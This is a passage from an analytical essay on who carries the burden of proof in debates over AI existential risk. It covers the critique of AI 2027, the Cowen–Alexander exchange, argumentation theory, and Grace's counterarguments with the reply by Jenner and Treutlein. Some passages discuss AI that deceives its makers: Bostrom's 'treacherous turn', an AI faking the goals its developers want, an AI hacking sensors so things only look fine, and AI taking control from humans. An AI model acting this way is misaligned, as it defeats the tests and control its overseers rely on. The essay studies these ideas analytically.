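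Nobody had to believe a rival forecast to find that bug. The critic made a mistake too, claiming that the write-up left out a parameter, and withdrew the claim when the forecasters pointed to the table that listed the parameter. Both sides settled these points by looking at the code and the text, much as Davis would have wanted.

The objections did not settle the shape of the curve, and the AI Futures Project decided it should have given superexponential growth more weight. Its main argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can never reach. So if such an AI is possible with finite effective computing power, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The group also argued that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. Someone who can manage a thousand-year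 project has little more to learn before managing a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may take a lot of specialised knowledge.

It answered the nanosecond objection by saying that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI would also start with a much longer doubling time, and the whole curve would shift to the right. This is a good answer to the objection as the critic put it, but the later part of the curve remains just as odd. With the original settings, the horizon goes from a thousand working years to ten thousand in about five weeks. The critic asked what could cause such a jump, given that the supply of data, computing power and researchers would hardly change in that time and the model counts AI's own contribution to research separately. The argument from infinite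 horizons does not show when growth has to speed up or by how much, so it supports the general shape better than the particular curve.

### Whether a weak model beats none

Lifland defended the forecast as the "least bad" model of AI timelines available. The AI Futures Project later responded that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which is expensive and pays off over decades, so it may be a poor choice if AGI is close. A person who refuses to estimate how close AGI is must still decide whether to enrol, and so acts as if they had an estimate.

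Ben West pressed the same point in the comments on the critique. titotal had objected to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models", and West asked which less shoddy models they should use. Gregory Lewis replied that the critique had answered this by advising people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoid actions that would "blow up in your face" if they turned out to be wrong. Lewis thought anyone who insisted on models should use a wide range of them, including some in which progress stalls, and give *AI 2027*'s very little weight.

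Another commenter, JWS, denied that a bad model is always better than none. The economist Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in national output. "Growth in a Time of Debt", a paper that people used to justify austerity in Europe, became much less convincing after others corrected a spreadsheet error. These are fair examples of models doing harm by giving a guess more authority than it deserved. They don't help the person choosing a law school, who needs some estimate of the odds, even a rough one.

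The critic, titotal, offered no alternative forecast and said in the critique that there would not be one. titotal wrote a scenario, "Slopworld", in response to the forecasters' invitation, but said it was not a forecast. In January 2026, when asked about the forecasters' newer model, titotal remarked that METR's plain exponential had held up well for nearly a year and that the superexponential prediction had not. That comes close to naming a less bad model, though the AI Futures Project had argued a few weeks earlier that so few data points were weak evidence either way.

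The advice about robust plans is separate from the objections to the code. Lifland agreed with the advice but found it hard to follow without probabilities for the various outcomes, and noted that the critic had never given one for AGI by 2030. Staying in one's job and changing nothing is also a bet, and it could go badly if AGI comes soon. The critique also mentions some firm beliefs, including that a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software in a runaway loop without more hardware, will not work. Errors in a timeline model don't support that belief, which needs its own argument. Even if every criticism of the model were correct, readers would learn only that it gives them little reason to expect superhuman coders in 2027, and nothing about what such coders would do once they arrived.

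### Starting from a low probability

Many skeptics would reply that they need no argument beyond their objections. In their view, doubt is the natural starting point because human extinction is an extreme prediction, and extreme predictions nearly always fail. Once they have refuted the arguments for catastrophe, they can remain doubtful without offering a theory of their own.

This reply assumes a low starting estimate of the risk. The odds formula behind Kokotajlo's burning-room argument shows why, if the evidence is now the existence of some persuasive argument for catastrophe. If an objection shows that the argument would sound just as persuasive in a world where AI is safe, the odds return to what they were before anyone heard the argument. Two people who started at one in a thousand and one in five would return to those figures, so they could accept the same objection and still disagree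 about whether to worry. The case for not worrying therefore depends on the low starting figure, which itself needs a defence.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* defends it by arguing that humanity has never gone extinct, so the base rate of human extinction is zero and any estimate of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero". Taken literally, this can't be right, because zero multiplied by anything is zero, so no evidence could ever raise the estimate. Starting from a very low figure would avoid that problem, but humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence for such a figure than it looks. However dangerous the past was, people who look back will always find that humanity survived, because if it hadn't, nobody would be there to look.

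A forum post, *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, makes a more careful attempt ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Its author thinks this gut reaction is the only way people arrive at extremely low estimates, and tries to find the reasoning behind it. In the post, a skeptic called Bob listens to a proponent called Alice. Bob knows that the total value of what people consume has risen for 12,000 years, through wars and plagues, and that the rise looks like a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. An existential catastrophe would break this trend, and Alice has a clever theory of why it will break. But clever theories often fail for reasons nobody foresaw, and when hers fails Bob can go back to the trend.

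Bob also has reasons to distrust the way the idea reached him. A bad idea is more likely to come to his attention if it made a good science fiction film, so among the ideas he has heard of, those from science fiction are worse than average. Alice would gain status or donations if he believed her, so he should discount what she says. And most discussion of AI risk takes place online, where people tend to be negative.

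The author calls all these arguments flawed and still finds the case for AI risk at least as strong. In the comments, the author estimated how much the failure of past theories should count. On Yudkowsky's model of AI, the risk would be about 99%, but allowing for the chance that the model is wrong lowered the estimate to about 60%. That included 20 percentage points for the model being right and 40 for a catastrophe from some other cause. Somebody else might give those failures more weight, but a general suspicion of clever theories is not nearly enough to make the risk negligible.

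A worse problem with Bob's trend, which the post admits in a footnote, is that a straight line on that graph describes growth that accelerates to infinity in 2047, where the model stops making predictions. One commenter noted that after that year it gives imaginary numbers for world economic output. titotal found the same defect in *AI 2027*'s curve. A trend that reaches infinity within a few decades is poor evidence for Bob's claim that the future will resemble the past. Another reader pointed out that the line measures things made on purpose, whether or not humans make or enjoy them.

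Several commenters accepted Bob's heuristics for deciding whether to look into a subject, but not as a substitute for looking into it. Once Bob has read Alice's arguments, he should either find a premise or step to reject or move some way towards her view. Davis's principle applies to Alice's side too. If a skeptic's objection deserves to be judged on its content, however few posts the skeptic has written, then so does Alice's argument, however much she might gain from it and however much time she spends online. One commenter, linking to a tweet by Yudkowsky, said that one side has a duty to provide arguments and the other a duty to engage with them. Bob would then have to engage with Alice's arguments, but he would not have to produce a counter-case.

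A rule of doubting extreme claims can have an excellent record and still be useless when it matters. *Rock is Strong* retells the story of a security guard who hears noises at night in a dull building and learns that they are always the wind. If robbers come once in ten years, a guard who never gets up to check is right on all but one of about 3,650 nights. But he would say "wind" on that night too, so the owner learns nothing from his answer. Similarly, a skeptic who would dismiss any prediction of disaster gives no information about whether the one about AI is true.

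### Uncertainty and safety

Cowen wanted a mathematical model from the worriers, but he had earlier given a different reason for not arguing with them. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023), he recommends "radical agnosticism". He thinks nobody can foresee the results of AI, so he regards every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also suspects that long argument biases people towards gloom, because destruction is much easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together.

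Scott Alexander, who wrote the narrative of *AI 2027*, replied to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accusing him of inferring safety from ignorance. He tested the inference on a hypothetical case in which astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Not knowing what the ship will do would give people little reason to relax.

Alexander tried three ways of repairing Cowen's argument. One was to rest it on a base rate, since none of the hundred or so major inventions so far has killed everyone. But Alexander could instead use the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, and claim that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time. The first set of cases puts the risk near 0% and the second near 100%, so the argument depends on which comparison is better, which Cowen had not discussed.

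The argument might instead rest on counting possible futures, so that extinction, as one of a hundred, gets a 1% chance. This doesn't work, because the futures are not equally likely or equally specific. If it did, Alexander could lower the estimated danger from the alien ship as far as he liked by thinking up more stories, such as that the aliens are missionaries, or scientists, or in need of uranium. The last possibility is that the argument relies on a rule that a claim without proof counts as false. Alexander compared this rule to early statements that there was "no evidence" of the coronavirus spreading between people, made when nobody had studied the question.

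He went on to say that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that any other number requires a specific case. This rule has the same fault he had just found in counting futures. "AI kills everyone" gets 50% if the only alternative is "it does not", but a third if the possibilities are extinction, survival under AI rule and survival with humans in control. Ignorance alone is no more a reason for 50% than for 1%. The demand for a case still stands, but it also applies to Alexander's own estimate of 33%. As one LessWrong reader noticed, radical uncertainty should make the optimists more worried and the most extreme pessimists less so.

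Cowen's essay makes another argument, which Alexander's reply mostly passes over. Cowen argues that the calm period Americans have lived through is ending anyway, so the choice is between upheaval with the benefits of AI and upheaval without them. He adds that AI might help against other existential risks, and he supports alignment work and has funded some of it. This is a reasonable way to approach a decision under uncertainty, and it doesn't assume that AI is safe, but it does rely on predictions. Cowen expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad and sees no prospect of international cooperation. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of a radical technology, nobody can foresee the good results either, and agnosticism alone doesn't justify the advice to "take the plunge."

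A critic who only objects avoids these difficulties. Proponents of the power-seeking argument have to respond to Thorstad's objections by repairing the argument, finding others or lowering their confidence, whether or not Thorstad offers a forecast. But a reader who finishes Thorstad's paper convinced that AI will never seize power has brought in a low starting probability that the paper does not defend.

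## The argument that the duty grows with what the skeptic claims

On a middle view of the dispute, what skeptics owe depends on what they claim. A skeptic who says only that the case for AI risk has not been made owes good objections to it. One who says that an AI catastrophe will almost certainly not happen has made a forecast and owes grounds for it. One who concludes that we should not act also owes an argument about the downsides of acting and how bad the outcome could be if that advice is wrong.

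### Burdens in a dialogue

Philosophers of argumentation have worked out rules that support this view. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, treats an argument as a dialogue and defines the burden of proof as the strength of argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. In what Walton calls a dispute, the two sides defend opposite theses and carry the burden equally. In a "weakly opposed difference of opinion", one side defends a thesis and the other only doubts it, so the whole burden falls on the side with the thesis. Thorstad's disagreement with Carlsmith is of this weaker sort, but a skeptic who puts the risk near zero is in a dispute with a proponent who puts it at 10%.

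Walton draws on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who held that whoever opens a debate with a claim carries the burden of proof throughout, and that the claim is presumed false until they meet that burden. In Rescher's model of formal disputation, the opponent can make cautious assertions, meaning "this is so, for all that you have shown", but only the proponent can assert something outright.

A presumption is a rule for conducting a debate and doesn't measure how likely anything is, so Rescher's presumption doesn't give a skeptic grounds to believe that AI is safe. Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century archbishop with whom modern accounts usually begin, wrote that a presumption does not mean "a preponderance of probability" in a claim's favour, only that the claim stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it (quoted in Godden and Walton 2007, *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday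 Argumentation*). Courts presume defendants innocent without supposing that nearly all of them are. Similarly, a skeptic can use the presumption to withhold assent, but can't derive a figure like 0.1% from it.

When both sides of a dispute have a thesis, one of them has to defend theirs first. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002), in *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof*, argue that it should be whoever departs from what the two have so far taken for granted. I go first if I accuse you of dropping my vase, but you go first if I mention that a train leaves at ten and you contradict me. Most people don't assume that AI may end humanity, so those who claim it should normally go first, and Carlsmith and Bensinger have done so. But each side eventually has to defend its own thesis, so a skeptic who has one can only defer defending it.

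People who only express doubt still owe a little. Rhode (2017) describes a rule that speakers must support or retract any assertion that somebody questions, and questions can contain assertions. In Walton's example, a politician asks why constituents are the targets of "savage and unacceptable cutbacks" and has to defend that description if challenged. A skeptic who asks why anyone should worry about a science-fiction plot has likewise asserted that AI risk is one.

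Whately also gave tactical advice that may explain why many critics prefer to express doubt without making claims of their own. He compared an arguer who could simply insist that the opponent carries the burden of proof, but offers weak positive arguments instead, to an army that leaves a fort it could hold and loses in the open field. This advice is sensible for a skeptic who has only expressed doubt, but one who has called catastrophe vanishingly unlikely has made a positive claim, and can't fairly answer a request for grounds by saying that the burden lies with the other side.

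Ralph Johnson's *Manifest Rationality* (2000) treats anticipating and answering objections, as well as giving reasons, as part of what it is to argue. Critics replied that this asks too much and leads to an infinite regress, since each answer is a new argument that will attract new objections. Johnson responded that nobody can answer every individual objection, but an arguer can answer the familiar types. Aikin defends the duty to answer objections by arguing that an argument can't justify its conclusion to an audience while known objections defeat it.

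On this argument, a skeptic who forecasts safety has a much more demanding duty than one who only raises an objection. A skeptic who says AI will be safe because developers will test it has to answer the well-known reply that a system may behave well only during tests. Thorstad claims only that certain arguments fail to establish their conclusion, so he has to answer only the objections to that claim.

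### Stakes and standards of proof

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford doubted in 2007 that the legal idea of a burden of proof carries over to ordinary argument. A court has to reach a decision, so it needs a threshold for conviction. People discussing a question often want only to raise or lower their degree of belief, and then crossing a threshold may not matter. On this account, two people comparing estimates of AI risk each need reasons for their own estimate, whether it is high or low, but they don't need a rule about who wins if neither proves anything.

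Anyone who has to act needs a threshold of proof, and where it should be depends on which mistake would be worse. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because, as Walton explains, convicting an innocent person is treated in law as worse than freeing a guilty one. Most civil cases need only a preponderance of the evidence. Outside the courts, high stakes can even justify acting on the claim with less support. Walton's example is a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were, even though he has no evidence that it is.

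A simple formula captures the idea. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the risk that a precaution would remove, and C the cost of the precaution. If people care about expected losses, the precaution is worthwhile when

p × r × L > C

A large L lowers the probability at which action makes sense, but a particular precaution may still not be worthwhile, because r could be close to zero.

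*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) answers Hahn and Oaksford with an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B opposes the investment. M will invest only if convinced that the property is profitable, so B wins if M stays in doubt. Everyday argument can therefore have the same structure as a trial. A skeptic who opposes a new law on AI would like to be in B's position. But unlike an investor, who keeps the money by declining, a government that declines a precaution remains exposed to whatever risk there was.

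### From 6% to 0.12%

The difference between objecting and forecasting is easier to see in numbers. A short version of the proponents' argument, the "basic case for doom", has four premises:

1. People will build superintelligent AI.
2. It will act as an agent that pursues long-term goals.
3. People will fail to align it, so its goals will not be the ones they wanted.
4. A misaligned superintelligent agent will kill everyone or do something about as bad.

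If each premise has a 50% chance, the chance that all four are true is 1/16, or about 6%. Someone who gives them 50%, 60%, 30% and 70% gets almost the same result. Skeptical forecasters in one study typically put the risk at 0.12%, about a fiftieth of 6%. To reach that figure, a skeptic has to give at least one premise a lower probability than these.

| Where the skeptic puts the doubt | Probability of each doubted premise | Probability of each other premise |
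|---|---|---|
| All four premises | 19% | – |
| Two premises | 7% | 50% |
| One premise | 1% | 50% |

A skeptic who spreads the doubt evenly needs four arguments, even though 19% at each step looks modest, at only about four to one against. They have to explain why the companies trying to build superintelligence will probably fail, and why any superintelligence they did build would probably remain a tool, although agents are useful and developers have good reason to make them. They also have to explain why alignment would probably work on a superintelligent agent, and why an agent with the wrong goals would probably leave humanity in charge.

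A skeptic who puts all the doubt on one premise needs only one argument, but it has to be strong enough to support odds of about a hundred to one against that premise. Good evidence that AI will soon stop improving might be strong enough against premise 1. Thorstad's objections would not be strong enough against premise 4, because they undercut a reason for believing it without giving a reason to think it false. The philosopher Dan Williams admits that skeptics have no decisive argument, so they may do better to spread their doubt across the premises.

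As with Carlsmith's six premises, each probability is conditional on the premises before it:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × P(4 | 1, 2 and 3)

The figure for premise 3 is therefore the chance that alignment fails in a world where people have already built superintelligent agents. A skeptic who gave premise 1 only 19% would be surprised by that world, and their ideas about how AI works would deserve less trust in it. They also can't count the same doubt against both premises. If they think AI systems will never be clever enough to deceive their makers, that is a reason to reject premise 1, but not a reason to expect alignment to succeed if premise 1 is true.

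Ignoring this can produce a figure that is far too low. Suppose a skeptic sees a 90% chance that AI will prove a disappointing technology, in which case each premise independently has a 10% chance. They see a 10% chance that AI is roughly what proponents expect, in which case each premise has an 80% chance. Taken alone, each premise gets 17%, and four of those multiply to less than 0.1%. But the premises tend to be true together, so the correct answer is about fifty times higher:

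0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 4%

Confident proponents face equally demanding arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 90% on the strength of this argument needs about 97% for every premise, and owes a good deal more justification than Carlsmith did at 5%. Proponents can also point to other routes to catastrophe, which would add to the total, so a skeptic who gives 0.12% for all existential risk from AI has to address those routes too.

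### Whether a dismissal concerns the facts or the decision

A low estimate of AI risk doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) offers a deliberately minimal argument and asks colleagues who dismiss AI risk which premise they reject, to find out whether they disagree about the facts or about what to do.

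Chappell argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time, and that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive its arrival, and even if progress is gradual, people might slowly lose control of their future. Chappell holds that society should not neglect a credible near-term risk of this kind, and that a 1% chance of a technology humanity might not survive arriving within a decade is enough to count as one. Chappell concludes that the risk calls for urgent research and precautions.

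The 1% here is the chance of superintelligence, not of catastrophe. If humanity had a 12% chance of not surviving superintelligence, the overall risk would be 0.12%. A skeptic could put the risk over the next decade at 0.12% and still accept every step of Chappell's argument, so an estimate that low may not be a rejection of the argument.

A commenter called fergusq, an AI researcher, objected to both the facts and the advice. Fergusq argued that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade is far below 1%, and that recent progress doesn't raise it because current language models lack abilities superintelligence would need, such as noticing what they don't know and learning it efficiently. Excitement about a technology is also poor evidence that it will arrive soon. Ada Lovelace was already warning against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843,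 a century before the first general-purpose digital computer.

Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen surprising progress, and that the present would surely rank among the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. Lovelace could have been 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle and still have given the alternative 1%. This is a good answer to the claim about average decades, and it leaves fergusq relying on the view that current methods are irrelevant. fergusq would have to be very sure of it, because a 10% chance that it is wrong, combined with a 10% chance of superintelligence within the decade if so, brings the total back to 1%.

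David Mathers, who works on forecasting, added a rough calculation for AGI. If AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within a century, spreading that evenly gives 2.5% per decade, and dividing that by five for the coming decade still leaves 0.5%. Mathers thought that was enough to worry about, though he admitted that 25% might be far too high.

fergusq argued that even a 1% chance would not make AI safety a good cause for effective altruists, because the risk isn't neglected (companies and governments already take it seriously) and nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. Someone who opposes action owes this sort of argument, because it would still matter if fergusq were wrong about the 1%. But it mainly concerns where a charity should spend its next pound. Mathers gives to animal welfare rather than AI safety, and still thinks society as a whole should spend something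 on the risk. The point about neglect also depends on other people continuing the work.

Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, guessed that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that means about 800 expected deaths, compared with almost ten million at 0.12%. In an earlier post, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell had suggested that society should invest something in reducing global catastrophic risks unless it can rule out a risk above about one in a million. Grilo's figure is below that threshold, so if it is right, it is a good reason not to treat extinction as urgent. But it is a much stronger claim than 0.12%, and his only support for it in the thread was that he knew of no quantitative empirical modelling that suggested otherwise. A lack of models doesn't favor one in ten million over one in a thousand. Grilo did agree that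 some research and precautions were worthwhile.

Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, finds the same ambiguity in a video by Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where he also works. Hattiangadi said that predictions of AI smarter than people by 2030 rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. She argued that nobody can say exactly what operations the machines would have to carry out, because anyone who knew would already have built such an AI. She concluded that the idea is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern. Häggström notes that this could mean either that the probability is insignificant or that people should ignore the possibility whatever its probability.

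Häggström thinks Hattiangadi's argument fails on both readings because it would rule out concern about any future technology. The only fact about AI it uses is that the technology doesn't exist yet. By the same reasoning, economists could not forecast growth, since most of the growth they predict comes from new technology. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and by Häggström's account Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Hattiangadi's reasoning would also imply that the letter Szilard and Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939 about nuclear weapons had no rational basis.

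Häggström's reply is convincing as an answer to a general rule, though it doesn't show that self-improvement is likely. The 1939 letter came after physicists had discovered fission, so there was evidence behind it as well as speculation. Häggström accepts that evidence matters, and recommends that critics engage with the technical research on self-improvement. Hattiangadi's point does count against anyone who is sure that superhuman AI will arrive by 2030 but can't say how. If she had stopped there, she would owe nothing more, but her advice not to be concerned needs either evidence that the probability is tiny or a reason to ignore a probability that isn't tiny.

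### How likely a possibility has to be

Any such reason has to include a threshold for how probable a danger must be before it matters, and the two sides have never agreed on one. In 2015, Danaher examined this problem in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, using Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Critics of Bostrom had proposed keeping an advanced AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many tests. Bostrom answered that a clever enough AI with harmful goals would behave well only until people could no longer stop it, which he called a "treacherous turn".

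Danaher compares this answer to a defence of belief in God. Some theists say that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons that humans can't grasp. Bostrom similarly argues that human understanding is too limited for us to infer that an AI is safe because it seems safe. Danaher thinks people might find the answer absurd, because it implies that a self-driving car could already be hiding its intelligence and that no amount of good behaviour would ever count as evidence. Or they might accept it and conclude that all AI research should stop. He leaves the choice open and asks what "modal standard" should apply to claims about what is possible or probable for a superintelligence.

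Danaher says in a footnote that an infinitesimal risk of existential catastrophe should not count, but that a risk of 5% or 10% may be enough. The skeptic's 0.12% falls in the wide gap between the two. By Chappell's standard, a risk of one in a million would justify some action, but skeptics have no obligation to accept that standard. Skeptics also appeal to bare possibilities, for instance when they say that some unknown obstacle may stop AI from improving. Both sides could make progress by giving each possibility a rough probability and looking for evidence that would change it. Researchers can test, for example, whether AI systems behave differently when there are signs that someone is watching.

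### Opposing action without naming a probability

A skeptic might try to avoid the duty by refusing to give any probability. They would say that they have no idea how likely a catastrophe is, that proponents have not shown it to be likely, and that governments should therefore leave AI alone. Cowen's radical agnosticism comes close to this, although he also argues from the benefits of AI.

The formula for precautions shows why silence doesn't help. Suppose a safety measure costs as much as society would normally spend to save 8,000 lives, and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people. Counting only those lives, the measure is worthwhile if the risk is above

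8,000 / (0.1 × 8,000,000,000) = 0.001%

A skeptic who accepts these figures and still says the measure isn't worth the money is implicitly putting the risk below one in 100,000. That is a far stronger claim than putting it at 0.12%, and the skeptic needs to give grounds for it.

Skeptics can avoid the larger duty by disputing a measure's costs and benefits instead of the size of the risk. Someone who thinks a licensing law would strengthen the largest companies and prevent no disasters can oppose it however large the risk from AI is. They owe an argument about licensing but not about superintelligence. But it's much harder to oppose every measure on these grounds, including cheap ones such as research.

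A skeptic might instead appeal to the status quo. Whately recognised a presumption in favour of existing institutions and another against restrictions, which he considered an evil unless shown to be necessary. Both seem to favour a skeptic who opposes new rules for AI. Proponents of such rules have to defend them, and *Burdens of Proposing* argues that even people who offer a policy as an option, without recommending it, carry some burden of proof. But Walton points out that doing nothing can also be a choice with consequences. The status quo in AI is a race to build more capable systems, so a presumption against change could count against building superintelligence as easily as against regulating it.

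A skeptic who demands conclusive proof before anyone acts still has the duty. Criminal courts set a high standard of proof because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one. A skeptic who wants the same standard for AI policy has to explain why a needless precaution would be worse than a missed catastrophe. Finally, a skeptic may object to the formula itself, arguing that people should not let tiny probabilities of enormous losses govern their decisions. Philosophers take that objection seriously, but it applies only when the probability is tiny, and a skeptic who refuses to estimate the probability can't claim that it is.

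## Lists of counterarguments by Katja Grace and others

Anyone who thinks the risk from AI is far lower than proponents estimate needs arguments for the lower figure, and several people have compiled lists of possible ones. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, listed the gaps she saw in the argument for expecting catastrophe in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022). She had not reviewed the literature, and she warned that other people might already have filled some of the gaps. She discussed the list and the idea of slowing AI development in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*.

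The argument she attacks has three steps. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. Such systems are economically valuable, training may produce them by accident, and a system with some goals may make itself pursue them more consistently.
2. What these systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Most goals give a system reason to control everything, and nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal reliably.
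3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will take control from humans, either suddenly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

### Objections about goals

The first step depends on the vague word "goal-directed". One kind of goal-directed system is a utility maximizer, which always does whatever scores highest on a fixed scale of preferences, given its beliefs. A maximizer comes into conflict with almost everyone. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, they could settle for red cubes, but not if both projects need the same scarce energy. Grace argues that a system can be useful without being anything like a maximizer. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The robot would reliably tidy the house,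 but it wouldn't search for new ways to do so or try to improve itself. She calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents".

If a powerful maximizer with slightly wrong goals would ruin the world, a less powerful one should cause its owner smaller problems, so buyers may prefer AI systems that are less single-minded. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

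A system that tries to become more consistent may not succeed. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, and decides to value the two equally, its preferences will still be circular.

On the second step, Grace accepts that an AI's values will differ from human values and asks how much difference people can tolerate. Humans' values also differ from one another, so an AI could have any of a range of acceptable values. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, might produce a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face either, but software trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose.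 A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, but a system that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation, because it might only pretend to have the goals its developers want, and then its real goals could be almost anything.

Even bad goals may be harmless if they are short-term. An AI that cares only about the near future has little reason to conquer the world, just as a player who cares about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to build up resources to play better chess in future.

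### Objections about power, and the corporations argument

The third step assumes that humans dominate because each of them is intelligent. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to knowledge that generations of people accumulated and shared. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not drastically shorten it. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would therefore probably not out-invent a whole society. It would more likely work within the economy, where its owners would collect its wages. But Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating, so her objection mainly weakens the case for a sudden takeover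 by a few systems.

Grace would also like some good romance, and control of the universe would presumably help, but taking over the world would require so much effort that she never considers it. It may be much easier for an AI, but someone has to show that it is easy enough to be the AI's best plan. She makes the same complaint about recursive self-improvement. Technology already helps to improve technology, so the existence of a feedback loop doesn't show how fast it is.

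In her last objection, Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to make those goals match human welfare exactly, and corporations can do things far beyond any individual. By the same three steps, they should take over and ruin the future, yet people generally regard them as a manageable problem. Perhaps this is because corporations consist of humans, or are not clever or coherent enough, but in that case, she says, the argument about AI has to include these differences.

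Nearly all of this is undercutting. The corporations objection is the clearest example, because it shows that something is missing from the argument but gives no reason to think AI is safe. The face generators come closer to a rebuttal, since they are some evidence that AI will learn values close to human ones, and Alice and Bob give a reason to expect no sudden takeover. But these rebut only particular steps or routes, so the conclusion could still be true. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", though she doesn't see how anyone could think it "overwhelmingly likely". She disagrees with the most confident proponents, but that hardly makes her a skeptic.

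### The reply by Jenner and Treutlein

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied to Grace seven weeks later in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They first revise the argument for AI risk, then answer her point by point. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, regardless of how it works internally, and they consider a long series of increasingly capable systems instead of one that is slightly better than a human. They argue that people will keep building more capable systems because some of the things people want are very hard to get, and competition makes them harder. For example, a party with an AI that places political advertisements might win an election against a party without one, but once both parties have one, winning takes a more capable system. Eventually, they argue, some system will be able to disempower humanity. They conclude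 that without big advances in alignment, AI development would probably lead to an existential catastrophe sooner or later.

This version of the argument concerns objectives that all of humanity currently can't achieve, so a house-tidying robot isn't relevant to it. A system that reliably achieves such an objective must use a new method, almost by definition. Jenner and Treutlein expect most new methods to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They cite the unintended side effects that training already produces, but admit that their view of how difficult the relevant objectives are rests on "fuzzy intuitions".

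Their best answer concerns small differences in values. Let U(s) be how good a state of the world s is for people, and U′(s) the score an AI gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than a small amount ε. If s′ is the state the AI scores highest and s* is the one that is really best, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

People lose at most 2ε, so Jenner and Treutlein agree with Grace that differences of this kind are harmless. But they expect U′ to be nearly right in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few. For example, an AI that learns from human approval might give a high score to a world in which it has hacked all the sensors and everything only looks fine. If it searches hard for high scores, it will tend to find these errors.

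They think the face generators don't show this problem because the software only imitates examples. Nobody has examples of superhuman performance to imitate, so developers would have to search for whatever a judge rates highest, and the image that a face detector rates as most face-like is not a face. Readers of Grace's list argued about whether this is the right test. One produced the most probable face from a generator, and it looked normal. Another answered that someone who wants a brilliant essay doesn't want the most probable one. A third doubted that an agent would seek out whatever most strongly activates its own concepts, since people don't choose friends that way. A weaker form of her objection survives. Learning human values approximately may be enough for systems that act on them in an ordinary way, but probably not for systems that search for extremes.

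The counterargument that AIs may have only short-term goals is weaker. If an AI could take over within a year, doing so might be the natural way to achieve something it wanted within three years.

Jenner and Treutlein mostly do not answer the objections about power individually, because they expect increasingly capable AI systems to eventually pass any fixed threshold. A commenter objected that the threshold moves. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire started with 168 soldiers, and a modern army could do it with far fewer, so by the same reasoning a single soldier should eventually be able to conquer the world. No soldier can, because other people have modern weapons too and plotters have trouble trusting one another. Similarly, people may get better at controlling AI and use some systems to restrain the rest. One of the two agreed that their reply did not deal with this well, and relied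 instead on two other worries: that progress might be too fast for society to adapt, or that humans might still own the economy on paper while finding it increasingly hard to get what they want from it. Grace's objections about speed and power therefore hold up best in the exchange, though they now depend on whether control can keep up with capability.

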